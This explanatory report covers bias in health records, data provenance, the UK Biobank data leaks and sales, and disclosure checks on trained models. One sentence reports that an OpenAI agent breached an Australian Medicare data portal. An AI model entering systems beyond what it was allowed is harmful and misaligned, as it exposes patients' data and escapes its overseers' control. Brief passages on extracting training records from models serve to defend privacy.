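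Frequent use of health care can also be mistaken for illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None of them is medically relevant to stroke, but people who see doctors often are more likely to have them in their records.

### Diagnoses that earn money

Payment gives institutions a reason to record some things more thoroughly than others. The largest documented example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. In 2025 it covered 55% of eligible people. The government pays the insurer a sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses, so recording more diagnoses brings in more money. Doctors in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, have less reason to list every condition.

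*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that risk scores in Medicare's private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects a gap of 10% for 2026. A legally required reduction will bring this down to about 4%, which still adds $22 billion to government payments.

MedPAC attributes the extra codes to more thorough documentation by private plans, incomplete reporting in traditional Medicare, and fraud, and says that separating all the causes is often impossible. A developer therefore can't assume that either file is accurate. If a model is trained on both, a patient who moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan will appear to fall ill on the day of the switch.

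Recording the type of insurance would only partly solve this, because insurers code so differently. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the government's standard adjustment assumes. MedPAC also finds that the plans' data on members' medical visits are incomplete, so the same file can have too many diagnoses and too few visits.

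The industry disputes the size of the gap. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the private plans, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the government's Medicare agency that puts the difference in coding at 1.5% to 2%. Part of the disagreement may be over what each figure includes. If the agency's figure is what remains after the legal reduction, it should be compared with MedPAC's 4%, and the two estimates are much closer than they seem.

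The payment rules also changed between 2024 and 2026, when the government phased in a new formula for risk scores. MedPAC credits the formula with narrowing the gap by 2.9 percentage points a year. That narrowing came from how the formula uses diagnoses, so doctors' coding habits may have changed much less than the scores did. A model trained to predict the old scores would have learned a formula that no longer applies.

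Agniel and colleagues cite a study of at least 100 clinical practices in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression diagnoses. Some of the newly diagnosed patients had presumably been depressed for years, but a model trained on patient timelines would learn that depression suddenly became common when the payments began.

English GP records have similar traces. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used the coded records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They measured how ill each patient was by counting the disease registers on which the patient appeared under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays GP practices for meeting targets. This measure is sensible and probably the best available, but it means the conditions in the payment scheme determined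 who counted as having several illnesses.

The same team found that one code, which clinicians can use to record whether a medication review found a problem, carried almost no information. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so a model trained to predict the code would learn how clinicians fill in a form.

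### Categories on the form

Patients can only appear in a file under the categories on the form. England's hospital data still use the ethnic categories of the 2001 census, which have no entry for Arab people or for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. The pandemic GP data, which Foresight used, follow the 2011 census and include both. The 2021 census added Roma, but no NHS source has adopted the change.

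*Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) checked the accuracy of ethnicity entries by linking four NHS sources to people's own answers in the 2021 census. About 43.5 million people in the GP data and 47.8 million in the hospital data had a match.

| Ethnic category | Agreement with the census across the NHS sources |
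|---|---|
| White British | At least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | At least 93% |
| Indian | At least 83% |
| Any other ethnic group | At most 25% |
| Other Black | At most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | At most 6% |

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculated each percentage as a share of the people the health service had placed in that category. So of every 100 people recorded as Gypsy or Irish Traveller in GP data, about five gave that answer in the census. The census could be the less accurate source for some of them, since some Travellers may not want to disclose their ethnicity on a government form. But for most groups the health records are more likely to be wrong, because staff sometimes guess a patient's ethnicity and the guess is copied into later records.

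Ethnicity records for minority groups are still often inconsistent, even when GP and hospital files are linked. *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information* reports an earlier comparison with the 2011 census in which agreement for Other Black was below 16%. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, which used 25 million GP records, found that GP and hospital records agreed for 96.9% of White patients but only 34.8% of patients recorded as Mixed. *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording* found 93.3% agreement overall and attributes the high average largely to White patients.

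These errors weaken the usual test for bias, which compares a model's mistakes across recorded ethnic groups. Suppose a model misses 30% of heart attacks in one small group and 10% in everyone else. If only 19% of the people recorded in that group belong to it, its measured miss rate is 0.19 × 30% + 0.81 × 10%, or 13.8%. The model would look nearly fair, and because the group is small, a tester might attribute the remaining difference to chance.

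Sex and disability are also difficult to record. Delphi-2M starts each history with one of two sexes, as the participant reported it on joining UK Biobank. The ONS took disability status from people's census answers. Diagnoses are a poor substitute for those answers, because two patients with the same arthritis code may differ in whether they can climb stairs.

When medicine withdraws a category, the old entries stay in the files. For many years, software that interpreted breathing tests used a lower normal lung capacity for Black patients than for White patients, so the same reading could count as disease in a White patient and as normal in a Black patient. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recounts that Black patients' lung disease went undiagnosed or underdiagnosed, and that in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that race and ethnicity should no longer be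 used to interpret the results.

A Black patient whom the software classified as healthy in 2015 still has no lung diagnosis for that year. A model trained on records from before and after the rule change could pick up an apparent rise in lung disease among Black Americans in the mid-2020s. A developer can reinterpret the original readings under the new rule, but only if the file includes them and not just diagnosis codes.

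### People with thin records or none

Someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses, and a model can easily treat that absence as good health. In Delphi-2M's training data, for example, the developers inserted "no event" tokens into each history at random, about one every five years, to break up long gaps between recorded events. A healthy person and a sick person who avoids doctors both get a run of these tokens.

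Thin records make people look too healthy, so developers often leave out patients with little data, but this makes the remaining population look too ill. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic at a New York academic medical centre or its affiliated hospitals. Anaesthetists put sicker patients in higher classes, and those in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A rule that requires a minimum number of results therefore selects sicker people.

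Some people are missing from the data altogether. Razieh and colleagues could include 51.3 million people, or 90.8% of England's estimated population. Many of the rest could not be matched to an NHS number, had not answered the ethnicity question or had not filled in the census. People who avoid both the health service and the census are in neither file, so linking the two can't show how ill they are.

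Some migrants without legal status stay away from doctors because they fear that the health service will give their address to immigration officials, and this leaves gaps in health records. NHS Digital did pass patients' details to the Home Office under an agreement that the government curtailed in 2018. A state that uses health records for enforcement therefore damages the data it later supplies for training, which harms people who already get little care.

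### Those who refuse

Differences between volunteers and other people can distort a model in ways that are hard to spot. UK Biobank's members are healthier than the country as a whole, and because the cohort contains no deaths before recruitment, the data understate cancers and other diseases that are often fatal. Shmatko and colleagues point out that recorded mortality also jumps from zero on the day people join, when the study measured their weight and asked about smoking. A model could wrongly attribute the apparent jump in deaths to whatever the study recorded that day. The researchers also warn that their model, Delphi-2M, is unreliable above age 80, where the cohort has little follow-up.

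An opt-out distorts health data much less if few people use it. Suppose 5% of people leave a national file, and a disease affects 20% of them and 10% of those who stay. The true rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%, so the file's figure is half a percentage point too low, even though the people who left are twice as likely to have the disease. A study that only 5% of people join has data on just those volunteers, however much they differ from everyone else.

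However, national averages can hide local gaps, such as the one left by Oldham's high opt-out rate in 2021. A model may work worse for such a community, so a few people's objections can lower the quality of care their neighbours get from it. This is the best argument for overriding refusals.

Overriding opt-outs would probably backfire. Many people refuse because they don't trust the institution, and using their records anyway would confirm their suspicion and give others a reason to refuse. At an opt-out rate of 5% or 6%, the gain in accuracy would also be small for most purposes. England publishes counts of opt-outs by age, sex and area, so developers can adjust for the missing people without using their records. This works only if the people who stayed resemble those of the same age, sex and area who left, which may not be true of patients who opted out to hide something sensitive, such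 as a psychiatric history.

### Moving a model between countries

Testing a model on another country's records can show how much it learned about disease and how much about the health service that supplied its training records. Delphi-2M's ranking score fell only slightly on Danish records, and it predicted mostly the same diseases well in Denmark as in Britain, with a correlation of 0.76. This is good evidence that many of the patterns it learned are real.

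The test was easier than using the model in an ordinary hospital would be, because the team first made the Danish records resemble the British ones. They kept only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, converted pre-1995 codes to the newer classification, removed codes that UK Biobank lacked, and chose Danes aged 50 to 80. Lifestyle information wasn't available, so they treated it as missing.

The score also measures only how the model ranks people by risk, so halving everyone's predicted risk would not change it. The test would not reveal a group whose illnesses both countries under-record, because the model's low predictions would match the low Danish figures.

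Delphi-2M's high septicaemia predictions for people with hospital records were part of a wider pattern in the British data. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model predicted diseases that appear only in hospital records at rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. It also reproduced UK Biobank's pattern of fewer diagnoses among white participants and more among poorer ones. That pattern could reflect real differences in health, in who gets diagnosed, or both, and measuring the model's accuracy can't show which.

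For type 2 diabetes, the model did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that measures average blood sugar. A diabetes code, by contrast, appears only after somebody has noticed the disease.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from the insurance claims of over 3 million people in Taiwan from 1996 to 2013 and the records of 2 million Americans. Combining the two national systems took a lot of work, because a drug such as paracetamol could have one code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese claims. The team used a language model to match each local code to an international one, kept only matches that it rated as medium or high confidence, and gave priority to official tables where they existed. A wrong match would become part of the history of every patient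 with that code, so the mapping is one of the most important things for a provenance record to include.

With the threshold set so that 99% of people without a disease tested negative, the model caught over 70% of future cases in Taiwan and over 40% in the United States. The Taiwanese claims supplied about 1.4 billion of the 1.49 billion visits in the data, so a typical Taiwanese patient had several times as many visits on file as an American one. Claims also contain codes that doctors enter to justify a test, which may reveal a diagnosis before it is official. Because of these differences in the records, the results don't show that illness is more predictable in Taiwan.

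### Remedies and their limits

The remedy with the best evidence is to predict something closer to the real goal. After the manufacturer of the American risk tool confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with it on a new outcome that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The inputs and training method stayed the same. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients under the old outcome and 7,758 more under the new one, a fall of 84%. But this remedy is possible only if the data include a better outcome, and the American researchers had unusually good access to diagnoses and laboratory results.

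Experts can make the labels when no code is good enough. Normand and colleagues tested whether a language model could find unsafe prescriptions. Because the review codes were useless, an experienced clinician read the records of 277 patients and judged the model's answers. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the problems and their solutions right for only 46.9% of patients. Most of its errors came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, and few came from gaps in its knowledge of medicines. These errors would not have shown up in coded outcomes. But expert review is too slow to label millions of patients, and this study relied on one clinician, who read the same coded records as the model and could see its answers while judging them.

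*Reweighting* makes each record from an under-represented group count for more during training. A group that is 10% of the population but 5% of the file would get double weight. This helps when people are missing, but it doesn't help in the worked example, where the data include everyone in both groups but lack some of the second group's diagnoses. Doubling the second group's weight would only reinforce the model's 12% estimate for that group. To correct that figure, a developer would need to divide it by the share of cases that doctors had recorded (12% ÷ 0.6 = 20%). Finding that share takes a separate study that tests a random sample of people, whether or not they have seen a doctor.

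Training on artificial patients doesn't remove the bias either. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model only on histories that Delphi-2M had generated, and it scored 0.74 on real patients, about 0.03 below the original. Artificial histories preserve most of what the first model learned, presumably including traces of how the data were collected.

In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend that developers diagram the causes and effects behind their data before training a model. Such a diagram could show, for example, that access to care influences cost separately from illness. Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that many different diagrams can fit the same data, so the choice depends on expert knowledge and further experiments.

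*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the outcome a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. That question would have exposed the problem with the American tool's use of cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would pass the usual tests of validity because it is well measured and predicts the use of care, and that reviewers who look only at a finished model may miss the problem.

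The quality label that Europe's health data law will require covers completeness and checks for bias, but a useful provenance record would also give the dates when payment rules and categories changed, the share of entries that staff guessed, and the groups whose illnesses doctors tend to miss. Health services don't know some of these things, and limits on how the data may be used can make them harder to find out. The ONS obtained the pandemic GP data under limited conditions for the Covid-19 response. Its wider project to produce ethnicity statistics used hospital, therapy, education and birth records.

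## Records of whether recipients kept the rules

Limits on the use of health records protect patients only if recipients follow them. Data holders rarely monitor recipients, so outsiders learn about compliance mostly from audits, breach reports and scandals. The fullest account concerns UK Biobank. Its volunteers gave consent, unlike Mrs Hall, but the hospital diagnoses it holds on them come from the health services of England, Scotland and Wales. UK Biobank also had approved users, a signed contract and a controlled platform, the safeguards that governments usually offer when they supply records without asking patients.

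### What researchers had promised

UK Biobank (2026) describes its access rules in a report by its Oversight Committee. An institution must show a record of health research, pass a sanctions check, and propose a health-related project that is in the public interest. It then signs the Material Transfer Agreement, UK Biobank's data-use agreement, which normally lasts three years. The agreement restricts the data to the approved project, forbids the institution to sell them or pass them on, and requires it to delete them at the end. Every year the institution declares that it has complied, and UK Biobank compares the institution's publications with the approved project.

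From 2012, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded pseudonymised UK Biobank data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all its researchers in 2021 and made it the default in mid-2024, when it blocked downloads of the files it supplied. Researchers could still export their results.

UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a widely used British checklist covering data, projects, people, settings and outputs. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, a commentary by the campaign group medConfidential, points out that UK Biobank had changed two of the definitions. A safe setting normally means a system that prevents unauthorised use, and safe outputs are results screened before release. UK Biobank counted its contract as the safe setting and its review of published papers as the check on outputs, but neither could stop a researcher from taking records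 out.

### Accidental uploads

Scientific journals commonly ask researchers to publish their code, and many researchers put it on GitHub, a public website for sharing software. Some uploaded UK Biobank participants' data along with it. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank issued 80 legal notices over such uploads.

Sources disagree on how often this has happened. In March 2026 UK Biobank confirmed dozens of occasions, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute had counted 198 instances between the previous summer and late April, when an opposition peer cited the figure in a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). medConfidential puts the total above 500 and says UK Biobank admits this privately. The counts may cover different periods, since UK Biobank first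 found its data on GitHub in 2022.

Official answers have added little. A peer asked for monthly counts and how long each file had stayed online, but the minister's reply in June, in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank* (2026), gave no figures. ICO's *IC-491869-W4D0* (2026) records that the regulator withheld part of the information when somebody requested UK Biobank's breach reports. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that there had been a "high number" of breaches, most of them "not very significant". That may understate their seriousness, since *The Guardian* needed only a leaked file and a few facts to find one volunteer's diagnoses.

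PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* attributes these uploads to the practice of letting researchers download datasets, not to malice. The Oversight Committee agrees, and its solution is to ensure researchers have no copy they could upload by mistake.

### Data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Alibaba group. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses.

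UK Biobank traced the records by comparing the sellers' screenshots and samples with what it had supplied to each project:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported data and offered them for sale.
- **Tongji Hospital.** The lead researcher said that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.
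- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital.** The codes in the seller's screenshot matched their joint project, but the dataset behind the listing matched a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained the discrepancy.

UK Biobank banned all four hospitals, though ministers had described three institutions to Parliament. UK Biobank can't independently verify the hospitals' accounts and doesn't know the sellers' motives. A second tip-off led it to a Chinese training company whose teaching materials showed data from a project at Soochow University.

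UK Biobank and the government believe that nobody bought the data before Alibaba removed the listings. This isn't certain, because Xianyu doesn't carry files and sellers deliver them by other means, which Alibaba may be unable to see. UK Biobank's contractor obtained genuine participant data connected with one listing, and the lead researcher in Beijing evidently obtained a dataset from another seller, so at least some sellers could deliver what they advertised.

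### How the records left the platform

The platform blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank had supplied, but it didn't inspect files that researchers had made. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the records and were then able to export them because the platform treated the altered files as results. An *airlock*, a checkpoint where a person or program examines each file before it leaves, is meant to catch such exports.

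UK Biobank and the government already knew that the platform lacked output checks. Vallance told the Lords that UK Biobank had been required to install an airlock since 2024, and that the government asked again on 26 January 2026. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government also agreed to keep family-doctor records off the platform until it had output checks, but hospital diagnoses stayed there without them. UK Biobank says the reason is cost, because checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It was buying an automated system due in 2027. The company that runs the platform monitored for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

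People may withdraw from UK Biobank at any time, and researchers must then remove their records, but technical support for this was also weak. The research platform offered an optional removal tool from October 2025, and enforcement was not due to start until 1 April 2026, according to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*.

### What the Oversight Committee found

The Committee concluded that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers' use of the data, to inform its board and to contact participants. An independent risk expert it appointed said that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale, because its own monitoring had flagged none of the listings.

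The figures on older downloads are more worrying than the sale. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before the 2024 change. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, and about 200 hold exemptions that let them keep data outside the platform. If the 700 are all among the 1,500, nearly half the recipients skipped the last and simplest duty in the contract, though many of them may have deleted the data and ignored the reminder.

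The Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them:

1. Tell the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Become able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of UK Biobank's own security.
4. Review how it approves and oversees researchers, and consider tougher sanctions.
5. Create a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data.
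6. Have recipients delete downloaded data, and audit them according to risk.
7. Install an airlock, manual at first, to stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research, with other cohorts, on the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

In connection with the eighth, the Committee warned of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. The experiments on coded timelines don't support a warning that strong for a small model like Delphi-2M, but it is more plausible for a large model or one trained on images.

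medConfidential calls the review superficial. It objects that the Committee held all its interviews in one day, with seven executives and two participants, and that UK Biobank's own lawyer was its secretary. The members also sat on UK Biobank's existing committees, and one of them chairs the committee that oversees access. medConfidential's claim that the terms of reference specifically excluded the accidental uploads goes too far, because the report discusses them. But it never says how many there were, and it leaves out Yale University, which medConfidential says a minister had named in the Commons as having broken the rules.

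By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The main complaint was about hearing the news from the media first.

### Since the report

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April for more than half a year. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) promised a phased return from September, at first without downloads of results, and only for institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and deletions. These conditions give UK Biobank strong leverage over institutions that want to keep working with its data, but none over those that have finished. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the public bodies that supply the health records also had to be satisfied with the platform's security.

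On 22 October UK Biobank announced that it was waiting for approvals and that an outside security firm had cleared the platform, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The University of Manchester's notice for a 16 December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening.

The ICO is examining UK Biobank's report of the breach. Separately, its criminal investigators are looking into whether a third party committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent. medConfidential notes that this offence applies only to personal data, so the inquiry makes sense only if the de-identified records might still count as personal. Any penalty may be light. In an unrelated case under the same section, a former healthcare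 worker who had offered to disclose medical information for money received a formal caution (ICO, 2026). The caution came more than two years after that breach was reported, and the offender was in London, whereas pursuing a seller in China would be much harder.

### Audits of other recipients

The NHS began auditing the organisations it supplies with data after Nick Partridge's 2014 review of its past releases. Auditors compare what a recipient does with the terms of its agreement and publish their findings. A 2022 investigation by *The BMJ* reported that universities and companies had kept their access after audits found breaches, some of them high-risk. Leniency can be reasonable, since cutting off a university also stops useful research and a recipient can correct many failings, but recipients have less reason to be careful if no one ever loses access over a breach.

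Since then NHS England has increasingly kept data inside its own environment, as it did with Foresight. There it can read the logs itself instead of relying on what a recipient tells an auditor. Vallance thinks probably every comparable British research resource except UK Biobank already worked this way, so the April sale is weaker evidence against the others.

The UK Biobank case is stronger evidence about audits. UK Biobank says it passed NHS England's security checks and audits before the government decided, in February 2026, to give it coded GP records. The sale came to light two months later, when UK Biobank's platform still let users take out files unchecked. The GP records come with a firmer condition. According to Becaris Publishing, nobody may transfer them outside an approved secure data environment.

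The US federal health department's public list of breaches affecting 500 or more people covers only identifiable information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A developer who misused de-identified records would not appear on it, because HIPAA no longer protects data once it is de-identified. When Australia's health department put billing records on a public website in 2016, the people who downloaded them had signed no agreement that anyone could audit. Audits of approved users also can't cover outsiders. For example, *Information Age* reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal that June, and that the government did not learn of it until September.

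### What agreements say about models

UK Biobank's contract forbids researchers from passing the data to unauthorised third parties, which seems to rule out pasting records into a public chatbot. But UK Biobank also requires them to publish their findings and return their results so that other researchers can use them. A team must therefore hand over a model's weights if they count as results, but must not share them if they count as data. The Committee's warning about reproduced records suggests that weights are data, but Delphi-2M's developers had already taken its weights to Denmark before that warning.

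PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has clearer rules. It distributes the Boston hospital records on which researchers tested timeline models for memorisation. Users promise not to share the records with anyone, and PhysioNet's guidance applies this to outside AI services such as ChatGPT. It suggests some cloud services that researchers can set up so that the provider's staff don't review the data. PhysioNet also asks users to treat any model they derive from the records as sensitive, and to share it only through PhysioNet under the same agreement. Anyone who wants to fine-tune such a model, meaning train it further on other data, must therefore accept the same terms. NIH's rule for its genomic data is stricter and keeps generative models inside the approved project.

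PhysioNet's approach keeps a model available to other scientists and records who has it. But it relies on users' promises, as UK Biobank did, and a user who breaks one can post the weights anywhere.

### From a health service to a company

Suppose a national health service supplies millions of patients' records, including Mrs Hall's, to a university for non-commercial research on diabetes. The university trains a model and publishes the weights. A company downloads them, fine-tunes them on its own customers' data and sells the result to hospitals.

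| Step | Who is bound | Who could discover a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The health service supplies the records | The university, by the agreement and data protection law | The health service, from logs and audits |
| The university publishes the weights | The university, if the agreement covers weights | Whoever checks files leaving the environment, or a reader of the paper |
| The company fine-tunes the weights | The company, by any licence on the weights, and by data protection law if they contain personal data | Usually only the company |
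| A hospital uses the product | The hospital, by its contract with the company | Almost nobody, unless the company discloses the model's origin |

The agreement offers no protection at the third step, because in English law a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and the company never signed anything with the health service. The university could publish the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use, but it would then have to notice a violation and pay lawyers to pursue it. The health service might have no claim against the company. European data protection law would help only if the weights still contained personal data.

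Proving a violation would also be difficult. UK Biobank could identify the source of the stolen records because participants' codes were still in them. A model's weights contain no such codes, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A company that offers its model only through a website never has to show anyone the weights.

Even if a health service discovered everything, it could do little beyond ending the university's access and perhaps claiming damages. It couldn't recall the weights, and the company might not know that the original data came with a restriction. If the agreement didn't cover weights, Mrs Hall's records could end up in a commercial product without anyone having broken a rule.

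The easiest remedy is for the health service to decide before training whether the model's weights may leave, and to put in the agreement the terms every later user must accept. An output checker would then at least have a rule to apply. The terms would deter some legitimate users, and a hospital abroad might choose a model with fewer conditions.

### Few breaches, or few discovered

Researchers who use these data object that everyone faces restrictions because of a few offenders. Louise Thomas, who works on medical images, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank* that many thousands of honest users shouldn't face more rules, and that some imaging work isn't feasible on the platform. John Danesh, who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, points to more than 18,000 published papers and warns that delayed discoveries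 also harm patients, though nobody sees that harm. The closure interrupted doctoral projects and funded research around the world.

The share of projects that break the rules is a poor measure of the risk to participants, because a single copy can contain everyone's data. That share does seem to be small. UK Biobank banned four hospitals, and more than 4,000 projects had downloaded its data. But if each of 1,500 institutions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1,500</sup>, or about 78%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a data holder can trust nearly all its users and still need to limit the number of copies.

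The recorded breaches were also the easiest to find. Anyone can search GitHub, and the Xianyu sellers were advertising. An employee who takes a copy to a new job, or a team that uses approved data to train a model for another purpose, leaves much less evidence. UK Biobank's platform logs go back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. For this reason, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that oversight should continue after a data holder grants access, and that institutions should be answerable for what happens to the data later.

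The planned audit of deleted data could provide the first real estimate of how often recipients break the rules without anyone noticing. The Committee wants UK Biobank to choose whom to audit by risk, which is the best way to find offenders but would reveal little about how common they are. A small random sample would be enough to estimate that. If auditors checked 100 of the 700 silent institutions at random and found no surviving copies, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% had kept one, provided the audits would have found any hidden copy.

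## Trials of technical means to keep or withdraw permission

A developer who wants to respect the limits on Mrs Hall's record may still break them, because nobody passed on the terms or because the terms don't specify what to do with model weights. Some remedies do little more than improve the paperwork. Others change how a model learns, which reduces its accuracy. Researchers have measured this loss, but mostly on models far smaller than a national one.

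### Writing the terms down

A provenance record is useful only if it answers the questions a later user will ask. For an invented model trained on English records, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example | What a later user can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | GP and hospital codes, 2018–2029 | Which gaps and coding habits the model learned |
| Legal basis | Statutory direction, then a data sharing agreement | Which permission could lapse |
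| Purpose | Predicting complications of diabetes | Whether a cancer tool is allowed |
| Opt-out date | Objections registered by 1 June 2030 | Whose refusals the developer honoured |
| Expiry | 31 May 2033 | When to stop |
| Weights | Must stay in the environment | Whether anyone may have a copy |

Opt-outs are hard to record by date because the list of objectors changes every day. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises the authorities that will run the European Health Data Space to keep a registry that can reproduce the list as it stood on the day a permit was issued. An objection applies only in the country where it was made, so a Dane treated in Germany would have to object in both countries, and a model trained on records from five countries would need five lists. Patients will be able to see their own opt-out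 history but not the projects from which their data were removed, so they can't check the developer's work.

The best evidence on how terms of use get lost comes from outside medicine. In the audit *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models. Popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had an error rate above 50%.

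Permission should be easier to keep with health records at first, because the recipient signs an agreement with the supplier, but problems start when datasets are combined. Hanley and colleagues describe developers combining old clinical archives with data from consumer headbands to train a single model. If one archive allows only non-commercial research, that limit ought to apply to the whole model, but a developer who has lost that archive's agreement won't know about it.

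Recent work aims to put permissions into a form that software can read. DARE UK (2026), a British programme on research with sensitive data, reported in July on a project that encourages NHS environments to adopt RO-Crates, a standard way of packaging research files with a structured description. The project aims to create an audit trail for analyses that run across several environments. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a more modest tool that already turns some limits into code. It tests models before release, using limits from a file that the environment's staff control and researchers can't edit. For example, the file might set a minimum number of patients for any group inside the model.

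Code can enforce limits like that one and expiry dates. It can't be used to decide whether a general model counts as Covid-19 research, which was the dispute over Foresight. UK LLC, a research environment that links volunteers in long-running British studies to their official records, leaves such judgments to people. According to its policy (UK LLC, 2025), generative models can predict many outcomes beyond those a project was approved to study, so staff regularly audit what researchers do with them. Outside a secure environment, anyone can also remove a label from a file.

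### Checking a model before it leaves

Tables are easy to check because a risky cell is visible. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues give the example of a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall died of a new Covid variant. Ordinary regressions need even less checking, because each coefficient depends on everybody in the data. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, describe the usual rule of thumb that a regression should use at least ten more records than it has coefficients.

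Delphi-2M would fail that rule because it has about five weights for every participant, but this doesn't mean it leaks data. The rule was made for statistical models, where a hundred coefficients is considered very large. A model with millions of weights needs a different kind of test.

Some types of model, such as support vector machines, store training records as part of how they work. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers may not realise this and that checkers can't always tell the records from the model's own numbers. A dishonest researcher could also hide data among the weights. There is little to gain from hiding data in ordinary statistics, but a whole scan or genome may be worth stealing. The one advantage for checkers is that researchers seldom ask to release a model, so staff can spend a long time on each.

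DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) reports interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments, none of which had a mature process for checking models. Its search for data breaches caused by trained models found none, which it attributes to how new such models were in health care.

SACRO-ML was one response. It works in two stages:

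- **Before training**, it warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree sorts patients into ever smaller groups, and the common default lets a group shrink to one person, whose outcome the tree then stores. The software can also detect when somebody changes a setting afterwards without retraining the model.
- **After training**, it attacks the model and reports the results to the checkers. One test assumes an attacker with far more information than a real one would have, because staff can't control which attacks people will invent after a model has left.

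Preen and Smith tested how far checks that need little computation can replace full attacks on a model. They trained tree-based models with many combinations of settings and attacked each combination ten times. The riskiest settings on one dataset were also the riskiest on others, and riskier models weren't more accurate, so researchers can avoid risky settings without losing performance. When the simpler checks flagged a model, the full attack usually succeeded too, but some models that passed were also vulnerable. Preen and Smith stress that a test can rule out a release but can't show that it is safe.

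The full attack is difficult to run on large models because it typically requires training 50 to 100 extra models on different samples of patients, to learn how a model behaves when it hasn't seen a given record. The Boston timeline model that Stibbe and colleagues tested for memorisation took four days to train. Training 100 more would take 400 days on the same equipment, and a national model could be hundreds of times larger.

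The NHS environment for Eastern England tried SACRO-ML in practice between February 2025 and March 2026, with £393,725 in funding, according to DARE UK's *VISTA*. The July 2026 presentation reported long running times, complicated set-up and little indication of a test's progress. But the project left the environment with a procedure in which researchers document the model and its purpose, and checkers use the test results to release it, send it back for changes or refuse it (Eastern England SDE, 2026). According to the project's summary, it safely exported *outputs* from AI models. The summary doesn't include the number of models released or refused, so it's hard to tell how strict the procedure is.

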